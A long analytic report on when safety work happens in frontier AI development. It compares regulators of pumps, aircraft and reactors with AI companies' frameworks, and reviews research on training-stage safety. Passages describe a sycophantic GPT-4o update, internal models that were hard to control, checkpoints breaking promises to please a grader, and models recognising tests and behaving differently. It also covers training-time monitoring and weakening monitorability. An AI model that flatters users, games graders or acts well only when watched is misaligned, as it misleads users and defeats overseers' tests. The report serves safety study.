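Serious faults still get past the regulator. In July 2025 Baxter warned hospitals that its Novum IQ pump could deliver too little fluid after a user more than doubled the flow rate. According to FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction*, Baxter had reported 79 serious injuries and two deaths associated with the problem. Baxter's letter told users to change the tubing or the pump before such an increase or, if that would take too long, to move the tubing about half an inch. Nurses therefore had to work around the equipment fault, possibly when a patient urgently needed more of a drug.

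### Licensing compared with procurement

The clearest advantage of an outside regulator is that the people who want the product on schedule cannot waive the regulator's requirements. A Navy program manager could postpone HSI and remain within policy, but a pump manufacturer has to satisfy the FDA before it can sell a new pump. Requiring approval also protects people who have no say in the purchase, such as airline passengers and the neighbors of a nuclear plant. Because every company in the market needs approval, a careful manufacturer is less likely to lose business to one that skips the work.

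A buyer can reward a design that exceeds the requirements and watch it develop, which a regulator usually can't do. The Army gave bidders points for a helicopter that was easier to maintain, but the FDA gives a company no extra credit for a pump that is much easier to use than the rules require. The Army could also put mechanics in the contractor's factory, where they saw drawings every day. A regulator that waits for a finished application sees the design late. Of the three cases, the NRC's review of the design process best addresses this problem.

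Licensing also gives companies a stronger reason to hide unfavorable findings. A MANPRINT specialist who reported a fault might annoy the program manager, but a test result that raises a hazard rating can delay an aircraft's sale. A regulator that can refuse approval therefore needs a rule requiring companies to report unfavorable tests, and enough expertise to ask for tests they have not run. When the FAA approved MCAS, it had no such rule and too little expertise to ask for the missing tests.

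The disruption caused by outside approval depends heavily on when the regulator finds a fault. Testing a sensor failure in the simulator would have added some sessions to the development of the 737 MAX, whereas airlines in the United States could not fly the aircraft for 20 months after the crashes. Approval also delays good products, and the harm from that delay is easy to overlook. If a new pump prevents dosing errors, patients remain exposed to those errors while hospitals use the old pump during the review.

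Disasters drove much of this reform. *Three Mile Island* (2019), a history of the accident, calls it the most important event in fifty years of US nuclear regulation. The 2020 aviation law followed two crashes, and the FDA's infusion pump initiative followed thousands of reports of harm. The 1994 nuclear review model was a partial exception, because NRC staff wrote it when they had to judge incomplete designs.

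In aviation, at least, the regulator knew about the weakness long before the crashes. A joint study by the FAA and industry reported in 2002 that methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory" and that the industry needed better ways to check how people would respond to failures. The NTSB was still asking for those methods in 2019. The crashes created the political pressure that the study had not, but they also led lawmakers to aim the law's strictest provision at the assumption that had just failed. A manufacturer could now measure pilots' response times carefully and still leave another assumption untested, such as that mechanics will notice a faulty sensor before the flight.

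## When safety work happens in frontier AI development

Boeing could not sell the 737 MAX until the FAA approved it. Frontier AI developers have some recent legal duties, but they mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready, so the timing of safety work depends largely on each company's own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs in safety frameworks, which list the risks they test for and what they will do at given levels of capability. In 2026 both companies paid more attention to unreleased models, and OpenAI added checks during training after problems occurred before release.

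### During training

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argued that developers can and should do risk management before the final training run, because it is less of a burden then. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, set a later deadline for most models. It required adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. Models with "Critical" capability, which could open new routes, also needed safeguards during development. OpenAI could therefore finish training a model below the Critical level before the framework required any safeguards.

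In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

By then OpenAI had already changed how it trained models. In August, after security incidents during testing and early evidence of Astra's abilities, it paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest planned run on hold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also required continuous monitoring of reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Software checks the model's internal activity at every token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that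 an alert is false, the company halts the process, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI had not been monitoring the model behind one of the incidents, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Any rule that requires monitoring from a certain level of capability has this weakness, since somebody has to estimate the capability first.

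Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored work needs, so a run on 10,000 chips would need the equivalent of 2,000 more. A training team would see the extra demand at once, but might never learn which accidents the monitoring had prevented. The team would face much the same choice as the Army manager with the badly placed filter, and a compulsory rule removes that choice.

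In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, calling for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would amount to safety cases, like those the FDA asks infusion pump manufacturers for. OpenAI described that standard as an aspiration and said it was still working on the rules. This deadline would also normally fall after the developer had paid for pretraining.

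OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides its safeguards among research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), gives some details. OpenAI trains models in an environment with no internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being told to.

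Anthropic's plans for training are broad but less binding. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a goal of keeping logs of all critical development activities and using AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behavior by people or models, and training data that conflicts with the company's published principles for its models. Anthropic sets goals like this in a public roadmap and promises to grade its own progress, but says the goals are "not hard commitments".

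Safety also enters training through what the developer rewards. OpenAI says it considers safety and agreement with its published rules for model behavior when deciding which responses to reinforce. This is closer to design than to inspection because it changes what the model learns. However, outsiders can't see how much weight safety gets relative to helpfulness or popularity. Decisions about whether to begin pretraining, and with what data, are even harder to see.

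### Internal deployment

Using a model internally can reveal faults that tests did not find. In July 2026 OpenAI restored limited staff access to a model it had withdrawn from internal use. The model could work for long periods on open-ended tasks, and its work had led to the disproof of a well-known conjecture in geometry. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that monitored internal use had revealed behavior that the company's earlier tests missed.

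Those tests were too short to catch failures that develop over a series of steps. Each step a model takes can look acceptable even though together they lead to a result the user did not want. OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into new tests and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. It found that models which did better on the new tests also behaved more safely in use.

Internal deployment therefore served partly as an operational test, with real tasks and real users. It was arguably a better test than some of Patriot's scripted ones, and OpenAI stopped using the model when the results were bad. But the test ran in the company's own working environment, where a fault could do real damage. By December, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company was also using simulated deployment, which might catch some of these faults before staff rely on a model.

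Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models and any internal models whose risks significantly exceed those it has already reported. At a minimum, this includes internal models that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The first report, from February 2026, covered the models' abilities and Anthropic's security controls and safeguards.

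Anthropic can publish its analysis after staff have begun using a model. Between regular reports, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. If staff started using a model on March 1 and the company made that determination on March 15, the analysis would be due by April 14, more than six weeks after first use. An internal period of six weeks, the minimum reported for Mythos Preview, could pass before anyone outside the company saw the analysis.

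Anthropic also has to explain in its next Risk Report how it decided to deploy such models internally, and whether those decisions still look reasonable. This gives decision-makers a reason to be careful, but it can't prevent a bad decision. The company may do thorough checks before internal use, but outsiders have to rely on its own account of how thorough they are.

### The GPT-4o update

Developers run their most familiar checks just before release. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, passed most of these checks, but OpenAI had to withdraw it within days.

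OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. The model had become sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened, and the account is fairly persuasive because it reflects badly on the company.

The fault began in post-training, where OpenAI combines several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

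| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers thought the behavior "felt" slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | OpenAI did not have one in its release process |

OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' unease alone was reason to hold back the update. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

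The user trial was poor evidence on this point because people often like being agreed with. A trial with ten times as many users would have measured their approval more precisely but still not revealed the fault. Similarly, the Army could not have learned whether ordinary mechanics could read a diagram by testing a larger number of expert technicians.

As in Boeing's argument over its radio knob, numbers counted for more than a specialist's judgment. OpenAI's written rules for model behavior already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

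The testers' remarks were not a clear warning. OpenAI says that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and that none explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests. A company that stopped every update that felt odd to someone would release very little. But OpenAI could have treated the testers' unease as a reason to spend a few more days finding out what was wrong.

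Correcting the model was much easier than refitting a tank. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But people had already used the faulty model, some perhaps for advice about their health or relationships.

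OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came from testers' judgment and the metrics looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for some updates. The promise to act on testers' judgment is more important than the sycophancy tests, which will only catch sycophancy. Outsiders can't easily tell how often OpenAI has kept that promise, because a company has little reason to announce an update it never launched.

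### Less time for testers

Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 that month. It said its testing was done in a relatively short time and that it expected more effort to bring out better performance.

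OpenAI's reply was probably true but incomplete. Automation lets a developer run known tests much faster, but testers still need time to explore a model and notice something nobody has thought to test for, as some of OpenAI's testers nearly did with GPT-4o.

A fixed schedule can also make tests worse. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round three days late, which let its staff get better results from the models, and that it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Its reason for the longer interval was sensible, but a model could then change for twice as long between tests.

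Governments now test some models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that a center in the US Commerce Department has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to run such tests. The agreements let officials examine a model, but the report mentions no power to delay its release.

Most other outside assessors have less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers share confidential information, they usually do so under private contracts and can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. Readers then can't tell whether a bad result was softened or withheld. Brundage and many of the paper's contributors belong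 to organizations that audit or evaluate AI, so they would benefit from more auditing, but a developer could easily disprove their description of the contracts by publishing one.

In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot that places assessors inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, and includes rules on the scope of their work, a secure room on site, talks with employees, disputes and publication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

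Even so, the assessors may see problems earlier than they could with a finished product, as the soldiers in the Comanche factory did. Their usefulness will depend on whether they can choose what to examine and publish what they find while the company can still act on it.

Anthropic has promised to get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of Anthropic's board, asks for one. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress in the field. The trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and the company asks them to publish comments within 30 days. The review need not be complete when the board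 and the trust receive the report, although Anthropic says it may require that later.

### Who can stop a model?

At both companies, specialists advise on safety and senior executives decide.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk? | Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders | Internal subject experts |
| Who decides? | Company leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
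| Who oversees the decision? | A board committee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the company's policy and approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model. The officer has more authority than MANPRINT specialists, who could only advise. Anthropic also shares its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and accepts anonymous reports of policy violations. Complaints about the officer go to at least one board member. These measures make it harder for two executives to hide a bad result, although an employee who disagrees with them still can't stop a model's development or deployment.

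According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with a less firm policy that separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

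Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This could well be true. But competitors are most likely to be pressing ahead when the pressure to release is greatest, so a developer can use this argument exactly when a firm rule would be most useful. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring approval from both the board and the trust when a decision to proceed relies heavily on comparisons with other developers. The company can also pause whenever it chooses.

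OpenAI's rule for alerts during training is firmer because work stops unless somebody clears the alert within 30 minutes. The people who want to continue have to make the case for it, whereas with the GPT-4o update, the people who were uneasy had to make the case for stopping. The rule works for problems that software can detect, but it would not have helped testers who could only say that a model felt wrong.

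### Old causes in new companies

Interviews with responsible-AI staff, who work on problems such as unfairness and privacy in AI products, suggest that the GPT-4o decision was not unusual. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organizations. They found that companies often acted on these problems in response to outside pressure such as bad publicity, and that their measures of employee performance often gave little weight to responsible-AI work.

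Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) reached similar conclusions in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* after interviewing technology workers who were trying to bring ethics into product development. The workers struggled to get attention in companies organized around product launches. Their concerns were hard to quantify, but managers rewarded progress on metrics. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships the workers relied on, and those who raised problems took considerable personal risks.

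These studies are small, they rely on employees' accounts of their own employers, and most of the work they describe was not on frontier models. People who feel ignored may also be more willing to be interviewed. But the complaints closely match what GAO heard from military specialists in the early 1980s.

| Older cause | Evidence from AI companies |
|---|---|
| Goals that nobody measured | Strong: ethics staff described it, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy |
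| Costs and benefits in different hands | Moderate: ethics staff described rewards tied to launches and metrics |
| Specialists without authority | Mixed: ethics staff often had little, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision |

Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that safety work can be at "cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It says it publishes goals to help such work get the attention and resources it needs.

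AI companies have one advantage over the old weapons programs in that they hear from users quickly. OpenAI recognized the problem with GPT-4o in about two days, whereas an Army program manager might have moved to another job before the first mechanic complained. But quick feedback helps only with faults that users notice and dislike. A user who enjoys flattery may not complain about it, and someone who uses a model to plan a crime won't complain that it helped.

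### Models that waited

Developers sometimes pause or delay work for safety reasons. In 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, withdrew a model from internal use and told journalists that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow more security work. This is the best example of safety work affecting the schedule early in development, but outsiders can't tell how long the delay lasted or what Anthropic did with the time.

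OpenAI's two pauses are weaker evidence of planning because both followed failures. They still show that its leaders were willing to delay once they had evidence of danger. Reinforcement learning also proved easier to interrupt than a production line.

Some employees think this is not enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees who understood the possible consequences of release feared executives would put profit ahead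 of safety.

The sources were anonymous, and "many" could mean a small or large share of the staff. It is also unclear how many of them had tested the models themselves. But the number of sources makes it unlikely that the report reflects only one unhappy team. Their concerns suggest that people inside the companies knew of the danger well before release, which was not always the case in weapons programs. The sources doubted that the people in charge would act on it.

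OpenAI replied by pointing to its new safety requirements. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

That remark bears on one solution both companies are discussing, which is to stop releasing their strongest models and use them only internally. This would protect the public from direct misuse. But a developer could then use such a model every day, perhaps to help build the next one, without running the checks that come before a release.

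## Whether earlier safety work makes AI models safer

The case for an early deadline depends on late changes being less effective or more expensive. This was hard to measure for weapons, because the Army could not build a second Comanche without MANPRINT and compare the two. AI researchers can come much closer to such a comparison by training the same model several times and changing only one safety measure, or when they introduce it. Each version may need its own pretraining run, so most of these experiments use models far smaller than the ones frontier developers sell.

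### Knowledge that a model never had

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text about dangerous biology before pretraining prevents a model from learning it. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. For comparison, they took an unfiltered model and applied "circuit breaking", a post-training method that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material.

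Under ordinary questioning, the early and late measures worked about equally well, and neither did much damage to the model's other abilities. But further training of the finished models on harmless text from Wikipedia quickly undid the circuit breaking, while it had no effect on the filtered models' ignorance. The filtered models also resisted a deliberate attack of 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards could withstand.

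The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who could afford this could probably afford more. They expect the text to be harder to obtain than the computing power, since the research dataset they used for the attack cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions.

However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking, the later measure, made this harder and so covered a weakness in filtering. Even together, the two measures did not stop an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the dangerous information.

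The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much extra compute a developer needs if it filters late. Filtering took 80 chips a day and a half, or about 2,900 chip-hours, and a training run of this size takes about 20,000 chip-hours. A developer that decides to filter only after pretraining has to filter the data and then train the model again.

These models were small and had not been trained to hold conversations. O'Brien and colleagues tested their knowledge with multiple-choice and similar questions about related but fairly harmless biology. Such questions can overstate a model's knowledge, because choosing the longest answer was right 46 percent of the time on the original test. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, which makes the result more believable.

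### Behavior is less sensitive to timing

Removing text from training data works less well when the aim is to change how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues retested models from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) and found that filtering out harmful text had not consistently made them more resistant to later tampering. They suspect that a model needs precise facts to help with a weapon but can be rude or obey a harmful request without them. A model may even need to have seen bad behavior to avoid it.

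Maini and colleagues therefore also rewrote harmful text. One of their templates turned a passage into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why the subject is sensitive. They added examples of polite refusals and put a special tag in harmful passages. Software could later steer the model away from responses that seemed likely to lead to the tag.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used these methods to test the effect of timing directly. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced the safety material at the start, after 20 percent of the tokens, or after 60 percent. They trained a fourth version only on text that was already safe.

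The best time to start depended on how the models generated text. With ordinary generation, the models that began the safety material 20 or 60 percent of the way through pretraining were the safest when pretraining ended, and the one that saw only safe text was the least safe. The researchers then trained the models on math problems, which can accidentally erode safe behavior, and a start at 20 percent held up best. With the tag-based steering, starting at the beginning was best.

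The models that started earlier also saw more safety material, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of timing and quantity. But quantity alone can't explain why starting in the middle sometimes worked best. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning general language first, but they did not test this. Developers would still have to plan in advance, because all the starting points fell within pretraining, but the results don't support a rule to begin "as early as possible".

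In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied how training text about AI affects models. They wrote millions of synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training text. They then gave the models thousands of questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own.

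| Text used to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model | Misaligned answers, questions matched to the documents | Misaligned answers, questions with no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The model also improved on questions without matching documents, which suggests that it had learned more than a set of answers.

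All four models then received the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose misaligned answers 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra stories of bad behavior also did better than the one trained on ordinary text.

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the good examples only at the end of pretraining. After post-training, that model gave misaligned answers 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model that had seen good examples throughout. Each version was trained only once, so the two-point gap could be chance. The late version needed only a billion extra tokens of training. If compute rises in proportion to tokens, that is about 36 chip-hours, compared with 20,000 to pretrain the model again, not counting the work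 of writing the documents.

A developer could therefore correct this kind of behavior late with a small fraction of the resources it would take to remove knowledge late. However, average scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. The questions also measured only which of two written actions a model picked, and a frontier model working for hours with real tools might act differently.

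Adding safety late may become even easier. According to *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), safety built in during pretraining largely survives fine-tuning, but it leaves the model less useful than safety post-training does and is too expensive to repeat for every model. The paper proposes building it into one small model and using that model to teach others. If this works at scale, most models could gain the benefits of early safety work without any early safety work of their own.

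### What reinforcement learning reinforces

Tice and colleagues did not use the large-scale reinforcement learning that frontier developers now rely on. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, says that this stage now uses more computing power than pretraining on balance. One recent model, Beam, was pretrained for under four weeks on 6,144 chips, then trained with reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 chips of the same type, which used at least 1.7 times as much chip time. A short round of corrective training still takes little computing power, but repeating the main reinforcement learning run could take more than repeating pretraining.

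During this stage, a grader, usually an automated process, scores the model's outputs. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they intend, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader scores highly. The two are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behavior whenever the grader is right.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then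 faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint might just have been better at absorbing documents. To check, the researchers also taught the checkpoints conflicting preferences about harmless matters of coding style. The tendency to side with the grader rose over the run, while choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little. When the researchers trained a model to please a particular party, the method also correctly identified that party.

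This is good evidence that reinforcement learning changed what the model responded to, but it comes from one run of one model, mostly on coding tasks. The run also left out OpenAI's safety training, so it doesn't establish how the released o3 behaved. Højmark and colleagues argue that such training may not be enough. A model that correctly predicts what the safety grader will reward gets a high score, so training has nothing to penalize.

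Why would a tendency spread if nobody meant to reward it? Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, answer this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that anyone can score from the response alone, the equation is:

Change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here *s* is how strongly a response shows the trait, and *ω* is the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if responses with the trait tend to become more likely.

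For example, suppose half of a model's answers agree with whatever the user suggests, and one training step makes those answers 1.1 times as likely and the others 0.9 times as likely. The covariance is 0.05, so the share of agreeing answers rises from 50 to 55 percent. This could happen even if the developer rewarded only correct answers, as long as agreeing answers happened to be correct more often.

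Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, which they trained on arithmetic problems that came with hints of varying accuracy. Their estimates closely matched the measured changes in how much wrong hints swayed the model. However, developers can calculate *ω* only after the training step, so they can use the equation to explain a change but not to predict it. In practice, it could help them notice an unwanted trait before the training run ends.

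The equation also implies that a trait cannot spread this way if none of the model's responses show it. The model's behavior at the start of reinforcement learning therefore matters, and pretraining helps determine it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines this connection, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Tice and colleagues, from the same research group, think good habits may be most valuable when reinforcement learning begins, before a model can acquire a bad goal and learn to hide it, but they have not tested this idea.

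More varied training might make the problem worse, because working out what the grader rewards can help a model in every coding exercise, while a trick specific to one exercise helps only there. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that greater variety makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Lambert estimates that current training uses about a million environments. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If developers can identify the pressure behind a bad trait, they could change the training instead of trying to suppress the trait.

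### Tests that the model recognizes

A late test is useful only if the model behaves the same way during the test as it does elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues write that frontier models are becoming more aware of their situation, and that a capable model may recognize a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants.

Suppose a model would misbehave in 10 percent of real situations but always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it recognizes 90 percent of tests, it will misbehave in only 1 percent of them, and the testers will underestimate the problem by a factor of 10. This is the worst case, since a model can also suspect a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway. Suspicion alone therefore doesn't show that a model is hiding bad behavior, but it does make a good test result harder to interpret.

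In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 changed its answer when a grader's preference conflicted with a user's. It treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code in the user's style. The example was hand-picked, so it shows only that this can happen. The researchers taught their own models about the grader through training documents, partly because a preference stated in the prompt looks like a test.

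A model's written reasoning may not show whether it is aware of being graded. Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are weakening. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

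Earlier testing is a partial answer. The rise in grader-following during the o3 run was visible only because OpenAI had saved checkpoints. An assessor with just the final model could have measured its behavior but not how that behavior had developed. The testing did not have to happen during the run, as long as somebody kept the checkpoints.

### The case for waiting

Some of the best evidence for late fixes comes from the same experiments. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise either 87 or 9 percent of the time, depending on about 20 million tokens of extra training, a tiny amount compared with pretraining. A developer could reasonably conclude that behavior is easy to change at the end. But the extra training changed what the model had learned about the grader. If the model is honest only because it expects a grader to reward honesty, nobody knows how it will behave when it expects no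 grader.

Developers who host their own models can also correct them after release, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. Circuit breaking is much more useful for hosted models, because outsiders can't retrain a model without its weights. The developer's own later training could still undo it, as the Wikipedia text did, so someone would have to retest the safeguard after every update.

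Early measures also require a developer to know what to prevent. To filter out dangerous biology, for example, the developer must first specify which biology is dangerous. A model's ability to break into computer systems may come from general programming skill, which the developer wants and could not filter out without ruining the product. OpenAI failed to monitor a model whose abilities it had underestimated, which suggests that even the people training a model can be surprised by what it can do. For abilities that the developer can't foresee or filter out, it has to rely on tests during and after training.

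Early measures can also fail. O'Brien and colleagues added false information about dangerous biology near the end of pretraining, expecting it to strengthen the filter. Instead, it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models still learned to recognize the subject from the invented text. A law requiring every developer to do this would have done very little to improve safety.

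### What has to be early

The evidence supports different deadlines for different properties.

| Safety property | Can it wait until after the main training runs? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of specific dangerous facts, if the developer will publish the weights | No, the developer has to filter before pretraining | Fairly strong, but from small models |
| Refusal to share such facts, if the developer hosts the model | Mostly, with repeated testing and good security | Moderate |
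| A general tendency to choose safe actions | Partly, since examples added near the end of pretraining worked almost as well | Moderate, from simple questions |
| Following the developer's intent when the grader wants something else | Probably not, because later training may only teach the model what to show | Suggestive, mainly from one frontier training run |
| Tone, flattery and similar habits | Yes, for a hosted model, though users may be harmed first | Strong that developers can change them quickly |
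| Safeguards against abilities that nobody foresaw | They have to, at least in part | Follows from the problem itself |

Only the first row clearly requires a decision before pretraining, and it matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. The important date for motives is the start of reinforcement learning, when developers choose the graders and tasks. They can still change both during the run, provided they are measuring the right traits.

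Mistakes are also harder to undo in some rows than in others. A developer that filters out too much biology can still give trusted users the missing information through a database, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest for hosted models. But if it filters too little and publishes the weights, it can't take the knowledge back. Saving checkpoints requires little more than storage, but a developer that deletes them can't find out later when a trait appeared without repeating the training run.

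## What AI laws and commitments require at each stage

Most rules for frontier AI take effect when a developer releases a model, which is too late for a measure such as filtering dangerous biology out of the training data. The five most important instruments in December 2026 are the European Union's AI Act; state laws in California, New York and Illinois; and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment by six companies. Some of their duties start before release, but very few apply before training.

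The laws identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, and most of the duties in its law apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois uses the same revenue figure, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. A revenue test spares small companies the paperwork, but it works only if they don't build the most dangerous models. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need another law.

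The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice turns the Act's general duties into detailed commitments. A company can show that it complies with the Act by signing the Code or by other means. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must act** | Providers of models with systemic risk | Mainly large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Six companies that signed |
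| **Before training** | Notify the Commission once the model is sure to cross the threshold | Nothing for a particular model | Nothing for a particular model | Nothing for a particular model | Nothing |
| **During training** | Code: short tests at points set in advance | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Whatever the framework promises | Whatever the framework promises | Monitor abilities and alignment |
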